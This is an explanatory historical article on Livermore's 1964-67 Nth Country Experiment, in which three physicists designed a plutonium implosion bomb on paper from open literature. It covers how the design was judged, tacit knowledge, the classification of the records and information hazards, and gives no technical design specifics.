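# The Nth Country Experiment: designing a nuclear weapon from open literature

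## How the experiment was set up and carried out

The Nth Country Experiment was a secret American project that tested whether a few physicists with no weapons experience could design a nuclear weapon from published material alone. It ran from May 1964 to April 1967 at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, a nuclear weapons laboratory now called the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Three young physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, designed a plutonium bomb on paper. Nobody built it. Livermore called the experiment a success, based on evidence that is still mostly secret.

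A fission bomb gets its energy from fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. Producing that material takes reactors or enrichment plants and is usually the hardest part of a weapons programme. A gun-type weapon, like the one the United States dropped on Hiroshima, fires one piece of fissile material into another. An implosion weapon, like the Nagasaki bomb, uses conventional explosives to squeeze the material from all sides.

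### The Nth country problem

In the late 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and American intelligence analysts worried about a "fourth country" acquiring them. The analysts produced their first formal estimate on the subject in June 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that collects declassified documents. After France became the fourth country with a test in early 1960, analysts replaced "fourth" with "Nth". The Nth country problem was the prospect that an unknown number of further states would acquire nuclear weapons.

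The National Security Archive (2025) cites two studies from 1960 as examples of the worry. One came from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US military. The other came from the National Planning Association, a private policy body, and included a technical report by W. Davidon, M. Kalkstein and C. Hohenemser. In *The Race Against the H-Bomb*, the British Labour politician Denis Healey (1960) reported the second study's finding that eleven countries besides France could make nuclear weapons within five years from their existing resources. Eight more could do so with extra scientific manpower, and another six would probably need industrial help too. The study estimated that a country's first two weapons would cost 150 million dollars from scratch, but perhaps 10 million if it already had the plutonium. On those figures, the fissile material made up more than nine-tenths of the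 cost.

Paul Doty (1960), in *The Role of Smaller Powers*, reported matching totals from a 1958 study by a group of scientists, and called the states on the list "the Nth countries". In 1963 the Defense Department made its own forecast of eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, compared with nine today. He called a world with so many nuclear powers "the greatest possible danger and hazard".

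The 1960 counts dealt with industry, money and trained people. Opinions differed on the separate question of how much protection the secrecy of weapon design gave. Healey thought that no purely scientific secret remained, but W. J. Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer who helped to run the experiment, thought that many people still believed in one. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) records a later briefing in which he described the popular idea that the bomb's secret could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. Frank added that most technical people would think knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. The history of the existing programmes was reasonably well known, but nobody had looked closely at the minimum a country would need. The documents released so far do not make clear how Livermore's managers came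 to sponsor a test of this.

### The operating rules

The organisers limited the experiment to weapon design, excluding the politics of proliferation and the production of fissile material. A. J. Hudgins, the Livermore staff member who became the participants' single point of contact, gave them their rules in a memorandum. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints it. The participants were to find out whether a few well-trained people could, with modest effort and no classified information, produce a credible design, meaning one that weapons experts would expect to work.

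The weapon was to have a "militarily significant yield", yield being the energy an explosion releases. Hudgins gave no figure. The closest thing to a definition was a scenario in which a small nation wanted a few weapons that would have "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, stresses that this scenario involved a government, because a terrorist group might settle for a far smaller explosion and would then have little reason to attempt such a demanding design.

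The participants could use any unclassified information they could get, provided that they could identify every source afterwards. They were to record as much of their progress as possible in writing. Hudgins also told them to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the exercise left out manufacturing and procurement, which would be a large part of a real programme.

The participants were barred from secrets, but they held a Q clearance, the security clearance for nuclear weapons design information, and worked inside the laboratory's fence. This was because American law made whatever they worked out about weapons secret as they worked it out, even if they were using only material from a public library. Their notebooks therefore needed the same protection as Livermore's files. Dobson recalled in *How two students built an A-bomb* (Burkeman, 2003) that the head of the laboratory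 offered him "interesting" work but could not describe it until he had a clearance, which he could not get without accepting the job.

The three participants worked inside a weapons laboratory, where almost anyone they met might know the answer and could give it away. Frank worried about "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" as much as about documents. The organisers therefore isolated the participants from the weapons staff and required all technical communication to be on paper.

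### How a request worked

The participants could not run the large calculations or experiments that a design needs, so a support committee, made up informally of senior Livermore staff, filled the role of the staff a real Nth country would have had. The participants wrote out each calculation or experiment they wanted, stating the problem and its limits precisely, and sent the request through Hudgins. Frank coordinated the technical side. The committee found someone to do the work and sent back a written result. If a calculation required a computer code, the participants received only the output. The staff doing this work were supposed to use only methods available in the open literature. According to Burkeman, the participants did not know whether a given result came from a real experiment or a calculation.

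The committee answered only the questions the participants asked. Frank compared this to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. He conceded that the rule might hinder the work and that no real Nth country would operate this way. But the rule protected the result, because if the committee had corrected a mistaken line of work, the finished design would have been partly Livermore's.

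By their own account, which Frank's summary report includes, the three participants spent a great deal of time wording requests and working out what the answers meant. In the first year and a half they were also embarrassed, because senior weapons scientists were reading their questions. They were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary", so they postponed some requests and left others out. Frank thought a more basic problem was that they missed the chance to explain and defend their ideas before colleagues of equal talent and different training.

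These conditions make the experiment hard to compare with a national programme. Unlike the participants, a state's designers could talk freely to their own engineers but could not count on a competent reply to every well-posed question. Without the correspondence, which Livermore bound as a separate classified volume, it is impossible to tell which difference mattered more.

### The three participants

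All three had received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson, from the University of California, Berkeley, had studied beta decay, a form of radioactivity. Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois, had worked on solid-state physics. Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, had written his thesis on the flow of liquid helium. Frank called them typical of the physicists Livermore hired, in that they arrived with no training in hydrodynamics (the physics of flowing material) and little knowledge of reactors. But when people at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

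Dobson and Selden recorded what they had known before the experiment. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had taught himself some of it for his thesis, and he remembered an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. He knew roughly that there were two ways to assemble a bomb. Selden knew of one, the gun type, but could not recall having heard of the other, implosion. He had taken one semester of experimental nuclear physics from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and who spent part of an hour reminiscing. The army had also given him a three-hour presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons. According to Selden, Pipkorn had no relevant experience either.

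Selden qualified because he knew little about nuclear physics, but nobody told him so. Before his interview in Washington, he tried to learn as much of the subject as he could. The interviewer, Glenn Werth of Livermore, seemed untroubled by how little he knew, which struck Selden as strange until he learned of the experiment. Nearly four decades later, he told Burkeman a similar story in which the questioner was Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. The version in Frank's report is much earlier and probably more reliable.

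Dobson and Pipkorn had doctorates and held postdoctoral appointments, though Frank called them "post-graduate students" in his preface. The headline of Burkeman's widely read *Guardian* article also called the designers students, and its text wrongly described the experiment as a US Army project. Within days, Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, pointed out that Livermore belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and that civilian scientists managed it. The army's connection was Selden, a reserve officer on active duty whom it had assigned to the laboratory as a research associate. The labels persist in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), which calls the designers students in its title and says that Pentagon officials launched the project.

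### From first ideas to the hypothetical test

Dobson and Pipkorn began in May 1964, on the understanding that they would spend half their time on the experiment for a year. They started with the library. Selden joined them in March 1965 and worked full time. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), he described the method as looking under one subject heading after another and stumbling across things. Since 1945 researchers had published widely on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and the American "Atoms for Peace" programme had encouraged the spread of civilian nuclear technology. The participants also knew that a bomb could be built, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. But Dobson told Burkeman that they knew authors had deliberately left out important ideas, and that they wondered whether someone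 was leading them "down the garden path".

The main decision of the first months was which type of weapon to attempt, since developing more than one would take too long. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury Department" told the participants that the country could afford to produce only one fissile material. They chose plutonium, partly because producing it would give the country experience with reactors, which they considered a long-term economic advantage. They chose implosion although the gun type looked easier and used more familiar technology. Implosion seemed to have more room for later development, and the implosion bombs of 1945 had given larger yields. They also admitted that it was a "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem".

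F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, doubted that these reasons suited the exercise. They wrote that a government in a hurry might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem, and was unlikely to ask its weapon scientists to plan the national economy. The objection is fair, since the participants themselves said they could have submitted a gun-type design much sooner. The time they took is therefore a measure of the harder of two routes, and a poor guide to the shortest path to a weapon.

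The participants later divided their progress into three levels of understanding. At the first, they grasped the basic concepts and the choices a designer faces. They thought the National Planning Association's technical authors had also reached this level in 1960. At the second, they put numbers to the concepts and specified a whole weapon. They had their first complete implosion design by December 1965, but they had no sound way to judge it until the third level, when they could calculate how the whole weapon would behave and revise the design in response.

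The physicists did not anticipate the third level. In the autumn of 1965 they believed that some further calculations were essential and that a final design was a month or two away, but it took most of another year. They wrote that they would have submitted a second-level design if they had known how long the final one would take, even though they did not yet understand such a weapon well enough to assess it. None of them proposed doing so at the time, and they felt that whatever they submitted had to work.

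During the first period, the team members worked separately, duplicated one another's efforts and tried hardest when the committee was about to inspect their notebooks. In 1966 Dobson and Selden worked together and more steadily. Accounts of Pipkorn's time on the team differ. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he quit after a few months and Selden replaced him, but Frank's record lists all three on the team in 1965 and omits Pipkorn only from the accounts for 1966.

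The participants had a first version of the final design ready in April 1966, submitted a revised version in September, and finished their full report on 14 December. They made a last change to the predicted yield in February 1967. The hypothetical test took place on 10 April. Livermore's staff assessed the design by calculation, told the participants to assume that the explosion had taken place, and gave them results. The committee held a small party that day, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", to celebrate "N = 6". China had become the fifth nuclear power in October 1964.

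The project used about three person-years of work over two and a half years. In the first eighteen months, Dobson spent roughly a quarter of his time on it and Pipkorn half, and Selden worked full time for the last six of those months. In 1966 Dobson worked half time and Selden full time. Dobson and colleagues estimated that almost half of the work went into the final report and other documentation, although the participants had earlier counted only half a person-year for writing the report itself. The larger figure presumably includes the notebooks and the paperwork that the rules required.

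### The log of possible leaks

If the participants picked up design secrets at Livermore, the experiment is weak evidence of what an outsider could design from open literature. Before the hypothetical test, Dobson and Selden therefore listed every occasion they could remember on which they might have learned such secrets, and Frank printed the list as an appendix.

The experimenters listed the buildings they had entered and the open days they had attended. In December 1965 all three went to a lecture on the weapons programme for employees' families, where the speaker said he would try not to say anything useful to any Nth country that might be listening. A colleague once asked them to lock up a classified document overnight, and they did so without learning what it was about. They also speculated about an interesting paperweight on another man's desk but decided not to ask about it.

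Dobson and Selden sometimes came close to learning about weapons from colleagues. When Dobson moved into a new office, a colleague said he would now learn how nuclear explosives worked and began to tell him something about thermonuclear weapons. Dobson cut him off and left. In July 1966 Selden heard someone drawing on a blackboard next door, caught the word "detonation" and left. He then asked the speaker to warn him in future. The man agreed and said that listening to the earlier conversation would probably have disqualified Selden from the experiment.

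In the autumn of 1965, the participants received just the kind of signal that Frank had feared. A department secretary rushed around collecting seminar notices that had gone out before anyone declassified them. From the commotion, the participants concluded that the seminar's subject mattered to the laboratory. They said they had already been looking into it. Dobson observed that the remarks in the log carried information only because the speakers knew about weapons, and that none would have counted as a leak if it had come from a stranger who didn't.

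The log is good evidence that the participants took the rule seriously, and nothing in the released entries amounts to a design secret. It is weaker evidence that no secret information reached them, because it depends on the memory of two people with an interest in the result, and Selden answered for Pipkorn at second hand. Government reviewers have also deleted parts of several entries and all of a section on a possible leak in the published literature. In addition, a participant is less likely to notice information that confirms a guess than information that is new to him. After touring the laboratory's explosives test site in May 1966, Selden wrote that he had seen nothing he "had not already believed had to be there". He meant that he had learned nothing new, but a designer working without feedback benefits from learning that his guesses were right.

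## How the design was judged and what the result shows

None of the released documents gives the result of the hypothetical test. Frank wrote in the summary report that he could put the experiment's conclusions in two statements, but government reviewers deleted both before releasing the report. The belief that the design would have worked rests on three brief remarks, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

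### Three statements of success

Frank's own statement is the best of them. In 1967 and 1968 Dobson and Selden briefed weapons laboratories and government agencies on their work, and Dobson and colleagues printed the final version of the talk. In his introduction, Frank said that Livermore had performed such an experiment using only unclassified sources and that it had been successful. He said these facts were not secret, but almost any further detail was. Frank had coordinated the technical side, and his listeners included weapons designers from Los Alamos, who could have recognised an unfounded claim. But he gave no yield or standard of success, and Livermore was judging its own project.

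Robert Fulton of the State Department's politico-military office called the result "a workable nuclear weapons design" in a notice that the National Security Archive published in 2025. He had heard the briefing at the Atomic Energy Commission and was inviting colleagues to another. The notice shows how an informed official understood the briefing, but it is not an independent assessment of the design, because Fulton was repeating what he had heard.

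Dobson's account is the most specific but the least reliable. He told Burkeman in 2003 that Frank took the two men aside after their last presentation and said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT, so the comparison could cover anything from about 5 kilotons to about 50. Dobson was also recalling Frank's words after 35 years.

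In 2012 Wellerstein knew only the last of these remarks and the heavily redacted summary report. He concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success, and guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. The two documents released since then do provide such evidence, because they show that Livermore plainly told the rest of the government that the experiment had worked. Neither gives a figure for the yield, so they don't settle whether his guess was right.

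### The critique by Eby and Germain

The review by Eby and Germain is the only technical assessment in the released record, and most of it is redacted too. The surviving sentences are unfavourable. Livermore's detailed calculations, which used computer codes the participants did not have, did not match two of the participants' numbers. Eby and Germain could not reconstruct some of the predictions from the data in the participants' report, and they noted a discrepancy that the report did not explain in detail. They wrote that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted", and they found another reason for caution in predicting it.

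Livermore probably expected a substantial explosion but rejected the participants' estimate of its size. That reading would reconcile Frank's statement with the critique, and Fulton called the design workable after the briefing, but the released text does not prove it. Because of the deletions, the size of the disagreement is also unknown. A bomb that released half the predicted energy could still destroy much of a city, but one that released a hundredth of it would have failed the requirement of a militarily significant yield.

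The participants were surer, and considered their design credible without a test, though they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without one. Professional designers have been more cautious about their own predictions, even with real explosions to learn from. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports on interviews that he and Graham Spinardi held with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. One said that tests almost never matched the predicted numbers exactly, and the designers considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield pretty good. They would not use a new code until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. If Livermore's codes in 1967 had passed similar checks, Livermore's calculations deserve more weight than the participants' own, which nobody had compared with an explosion.

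### When the participants learned the outcome

The sources differ on when Dobson and Selden learned their results. Both reports from the 1960s state that the two men received the test results and then answered questions about them, and the final briefing drew on some of those answers. According to Burkeman, however, they toured Washington for two weeks without knowing whether they had succeeded, and learned the outcome from Frank only after the final talk at Livermore. The National Security Archive follows Burkeman's version.

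The earlier record is better evidence. In the printed briefing, Frank announced that the experiment had succeeded and then handed over to Dobson and Selden, so they must have heard him. Selden opened by saying they would describe how they had designed a credible explosive with a militarily significant yield. Even before the briefing, the cake at the party on the day of the test had a message welcoming them to the club.

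Some of the conflict may come from different ideas of what counted as the outcome. Livermore wanted to keep classified information from the two men during the tour and told their listeners not to reveal any in their questions. The two men may have received simulated measurements and a general verdict in 1967, and heard only later how their bomb compared with a real one. If so, the outcome Dobson remembered learning from Frank was the size of the explosion.

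### Could anyone have done it?

The evidence shows only that one selected team, with a weapons laboratory doing calculations on request, found the open literature of the mid-1960s sufficient for a paper design that the laboratory judged credible. Popular accounts make broader claims. The summary of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), a magazine article based on interviews with the participants, states that three postdocs "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working atom bomb. Burkeman wrote that 40 years earlier "anyone" had worked out how to make one.

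Fissile material is the largest obstacle that these claims leave out. For the summary report, C. R. Henry of Livermore estimated what a country would need to make five to ten of the participants' weapons a year. The plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in the money of the time. Henry called this the major expense of the weapon. He expected the plutonium supply to limit production, so the separate factory turning it into weapons would normally work only one shift a day. That factory would still need a staff of about 400, who would do about as much work in two days as the participants did in the whole experiment. This comparison somewhat understates the design effort because it omits the Livermore staff who answered the participants' requests, but the difference is very large.

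The organisers told the participants to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and Henry's factory also gives some idea of the work this left out. Selden told Burkeman that the finished specification was so complete that "Joe's Machine Shop downtown" could have made the device. Henry planned about ten buildings, with explosives plants, workshops and a remote test bunker, partly because he was costing regular production while Selden was talking about a single bomb. Other Livermore specialists argued in the report's appendices that much of the manufacturing technology was public as well, and that competent chemical engineers could run the processing plants. They did not have to demonstrate this, and nobody tested whether a team could build a working device from the drawings.

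Livermore also gave the participants unusual help by answering well-posed questions competently and running calculations on computers that few countries could have matched. Access to such computing power is less of an advantage now. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out in the 1990s that anyone could by then buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

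Frank said at the briefings that Livermore was strict in hiring physicists and even stricter in choosing postdocs, from whom it wanted proven ability in independent research. He estimated that the three participants were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The result therefore does not show that just anyone could design a bomb. But the need for such people would not have stopped many governments, because a state that wanted a bomb would also choose its best people, and a quarter of all physics PhDs is a large pool.

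The result from one team cannot show how often such teams would succeed. Livermore did not run a second team or a comparison group with more or less help. It also let the participants decide when to stop, and the project took almost three years instead of the planned one. With a fixed deadline, they might have had to submit their December 1965 design, which they could not yet assess.

The participants answered some of these points well. They worked part-time for much of the project, lacked ordinary discussion with colleagues and could have submitted a gun-type design much sooner. They also thought their task was harder in one respect than real weapons work, because weapons designers can see their device being built and change it before the test. These handicaps suggest that a full-time national team could have produced a paper design faster, but not that plutonium would cost less or that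 the weapon would be easier to manufacture.

Selden recalled that some people at the briefings had hoped designing a bomb would be very hard, while others thought a high-school student could do it in a garage. He took a middle position, describing the task as a straightforward technical problem involving rather sophisticated physics. He told Burkeman that many people overstate how easy it is, since there are "thousands of ways to do it wrong".

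Both men worried about terrorism in later life. Dobson thought that terrorists with the right materials and a bit of luck could easily build a bomb, while Selden thought it possible for a group with great technical skill and a lot of resources. Their experiment is weak evidence for either view, because they were designing for a government and chose a difficult type of weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with fissile material could make a crude bomb using ordinary equipment. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, he later co-wrote a more cautious analysis that stressed how many kinds of specialist such a group would need.

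### The role of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) generalized an idea like Frank's, that understanding is harder to transfer than documents. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and personal contact and cannot fully put into writing. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. If weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, and designers stop work without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the weapon even with all the designers' documents.

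The book version of the argument begins with the wartime project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, guessed that three experienced men and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff less than three years after the first plans for the laboratory. Most of the unexpected work was engineering that the physicists had thought would be simple.

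The interviews with weapons staff supported the same conclusion. Designers said that a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found that he could not put the knowledge into writing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Officials questioned why the Soviet chief designer, Yuli Khariton, needed as many as the 70 people he asked for, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain's copy took five years, even though it had sent more than twenty scientists to Los Alamos.

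The case has weaknesses, and the two sociologists point out most of them. Some of the designers they interviewed had a motive to stress judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. Most had worked on compact modern weapons with small margins for error, whereas larger, simpler weapons tolerate more error. Every country that had tested a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which counts against a theory that relies so heavily on skills passed from person to person. Livermore's first three tests, by contrast, were failures or disappointments in 1953 and 1954, even though its staff could read Los Alamos's files. Few of the original staff had designed a weapon before, but the poor results were also partly due to their deliberate avoidance of Los Alamos's designs.

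The Nth Country Experiment is not part of this evidence. In a passage on public knowledge, MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports that undergraduates and scientists awaiting clearance at the weapons laboratories had drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents. The scientists sound a little like the Livermore participants, except that the participants already had their clearances.

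The experiment would have been a useful test case, and its result is mixed. It counts against the strong claim that a designer must learn from another designer, since the participants avoided every conversation about weapons and still produced a design that Livermore accepted. But they trusted a yield that experienced designers did not, which is the kind of mistake we would expect if the argument were right.

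Some tacit knowledge may also have reached the participants through the support committee. MacKenzie's interviewees said that deciding which approximations to make in a weapons code takes experienced judgement. If the Livermore staff who answered the requests used such judgement, the participants benefited from it whenever they received a result, even if every method came from the open literature.

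Iraq's programme is a closer match to the real problem. From the mid-1970s its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly and bought a lot of equipment from Western companies. By 1991 they had at least five designs, each better than the last, but no final one. Israel had bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply their plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the slow progress more generally to a shortage of skilled people. Iraq probably wanted a warhead small enough for a missile, which was harder to design than the device Livermore had asked for.

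Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes almost never hired foreign experts. They relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained in foreign civilian laboratories. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne in the United States. This agrees with the experiment's finding that capable physicists with no weapons background can learn the subject. But these scientists went abroad for practical experience, which the experiment's participants did not need because they never had to make anything.

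### Nuclear powers since the 1960s

Kennedy's fear of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 did not come true. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and dismantled them in the early 1990s. The participants did better with a narrower forecast, writing in December 1966 that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year. China did so in 1967.

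Design information has spread much faster than the weapons. By the late 1980s, as MacKenzie and Spinardi note, an illustrated coffee-table book could discuss the design of atomic and hydrogen bombs in detail. Secrecy about design is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the number of nuclear states has stayed low. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, thought that nations must ultimately be persuaded that they are safer without the weapons.

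But the count cannot show how hard the design step is. A state is counted only if it wants nuclear weapons, obtains the fissile material, designs a bomb and builds it. A government that decided against nuclear weapons provides no evidence of how its physicists would have fared. In the countries that went ahead, the design work took place alongside years of effort to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so the length of a programme does not show how long the design alone would have taken. A better comparison would be a country that already had the material and lacked only a design. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, every national programme up to the mid-1990s had to produce its own material, with the partial exception of Israel's.

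## What was kept secret and the question of information hazards

Most of Livermore's records of the experiment are still secret, although the participants worked from publications that anyone could read. The full records would show much more about how hard the design step was.

### How public information became secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power. Congress explicitly added weapon design to the definition when it replaced the Act in 1954. Most other American secrets become secret when an official decides that they need protection. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is instead "born classified". It belongs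 to the category from the moment someone produces it, and the government can only choose whether to declassify it.

The rule applies to private citizens as well as government staff. Anyone may generate Restricted Data, but the Act prohibits passing it to unauthorised people. Quist points out that a person without a clearance could work something out and then have no right to possess it. Livermore avoided that problem by clearing the participants, but it kept other people's secrets from them until September 1968. Dobson and colleagues record that Livermore then ended the experiment with a "no holds barred" discussion and told the two men about the history and current state of American weapons design.

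*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that only one court has directly addressed born-classified information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb based on unclassified sources, and a federal district judge issued an injunction against publication. The government dropped the case, *United States v. Progressive*, after essentially the same information came out elsewhere, and the magazine published the article that November. No higher court ruled, so it is still unclear whether the government can lawfully stop someone from publishing a design assembled from public sources.

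### What the government has released

Livermore could say little openly beyond the fact that the experiment had succeeded using only unclassified sources. The project produced four reports, all with unclassified titles and secret contents. At the briefings, Frank repeated someone's remark that his talk ought to be marked "Unclassified-Restricted Data", then reminded his listeners that the talk was legally Secret.

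The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's files, released part of the summary report in 1995. Burr writes that it did so after the National Security Archive filed a Freedom of Information Act request. Wide publicity came only in 2003, with the articles by Stober and Burkeman. This is probably why 2003 often appears as the release date, as in the Wikimedia Commons description of Frank's report.

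Dobson, Selden and Frank finished the report on the briefings in 1969, but it reached the public only in January 2025, three decades after the summary report did. The National Security Archive published a copy from the files of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee of Congress that oversaw the nuclear programme. Reviewers had deleted so much that many of its roughly 75 pages contain little more than a citation of the law that justifies the deletion. They may have deleted more than their department's earlier decisions required. For example, the summary report explains why the participants chose plutonium implosion, but no such explanation survives in the later report. The Archive has appealed, arguing that the department may have withheld facts it had already released. By October 2025 the Archive had listed no further release on the experiment among its nuclear postings.

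The participants' own design report is still entirely secret. Durso (2019) asked for it through MuckRock, a website for filing and publishing records requests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, replied that it had found the document but that a declassification review would take "quite a long time". It offered him the summary report instead. He asked for the review anyway, and in September 2025 MuckRock still listed the request as awaiting a response. The agency's recent practice gives little reason to expect the review to release much of the report. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the agency blacked out an entire unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium.

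### The missing bibliography

Reviewers deleted the entire bibliography from the summary report, along with all discussion of the publications that the participants had consulted. The rules had allowed the participants to use only public documents, but a list of those documents would still be useful to anyone who wanted to repeat the work.

The participants searched the library themselves and, soon after they started, requested a literature search on a list of subjects. Their bibliography would give a successor the results of both searches. Unlike a library catalogue, it would also show which items people who went on to produce a successful design had found worth reading.

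The questions officials asked at the briefings suggest what else the participants could have passed on. They asked what sort of library the work required, whether any document had been particularly misleading, and what the participants would now tell their spies to steal. Dobson and colleagues printed considered replies, but reviewers removed all three answers. The answer about spies might be more sensitive than the bibliography, because it would identify what the open literature lacked.

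It is hard to say how much time the bibliography would save a weapons programme. Much of the participants' work in 1966 was calculation and revision, which a reading list could not have replaced. They named a few of their sources to journalists in 2003, and the public literature has grown greatly since the 1960s. The bibliography is therefore probably less useful to a weapons programme now than in 1967, though only someone who has seen it could be sure.

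### Different kinds of dangerous information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) named the problem the reviewers had faced. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these risks partly by the form the information takes, and three of his types match what the experiment produced.

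The first is an idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without details. Learning that something is possible can be enough to set others to work on it. In 1945 testimony quoted by Burr, General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, said "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", and that the world's scientists had learned more from this than they could have from anything else. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, accordingly counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information. He counts Nagasaki as the second, because it revealed that plutonium worked in a bomb.

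The bibliography is an attention hazard. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a great deal to search through, and pointing to the promising parts helps them even if everything there is already public. The finished design is a data hazard, like Bostrom's example of a weapon blueprint, because it would save a later designer most of the thinking as well as the search.

On this scheme, the government protected the design and the reading list but left an idea hazard unprotected. Everyone knew by 1967 that atomic bombs worked, but it was news that three newcomers could design one from the open literature. That might have encouraged a government that doubted its own physicists. It was also a useful warning to anyone relying on secrecy to prevent proliferation, and it would have been hard to give the warning without also giving the encouragement.

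Concealment can give information away too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. After the war, according to Time, the chemist Irving Langmuir told a congressional committee that the American military had refused to let atomic scientists attend a meeting in Moscow in June 1945, and that this should have tipped off the Russians. The deletions from the Livermore reports are a milder case because they reveal that the public literature of the 1960s contained something worth hiding, but not where it was.

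### Whether secrecy is worth keeping

Some of the scientists who built the first bombs doubted that secrecy would work for long. In November 1945 a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer advised Groves on what to declassify. Its members accepted that there might be good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the United States "disastrously" in the long run. In August 1946 a group of senior reviewers told Groves that the facts of nature "cannot long be kept as classified information".

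When officials prepared the Smyth Report, the government's public account of the bomb project, one ground for including a fact was that a small group could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist gives the size of the group as 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior. The Livermore participants used about three person-years, a fifth of what that group would use in a year. This suggests that by the 1960s rediscovering a basic design took little labor, though the comparison is loose because the participants had twenty more years of published research and the help of a weapons laboratory, and because the Smyth Report left out the construction of the bomb.

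If so, secrecy about design mainly stops people who are less capable than the participants, whereas controls on plutonium and enriched uranium obstruct everyone, including those who already have a design. Wellerstein makes a similar argument in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, preferring policies that physically constrain weapons development to ones that try "to keep people ignorant". Secrecy can also keep a government's own leaders ignorant. According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, President Truman and his senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the American stockpile as it grew. Secrecy about the Nth Country Experiment prevents outsiders from checking a result from which people still draw lessons about proliferation.

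The best historical evidence for secrecy comes from 1940, when American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Publication would have corrected their mistake, though no policy can count on an opponent making one. By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had a policy statement that explicitly put slowing hostile nations ahead of advancing American progress.

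The experiment also supports this argument. Able physicists took two and a half years to produce their design, and they would surely have finished sooner with a list of the right sources or a sketch of the answer. A weaker team might not have finished. Even Burr, whose organisation works to get documents released, wrote in 2003 that it was hard to fault the department's caution at a time when al-Qaeda was seeking a bomb.

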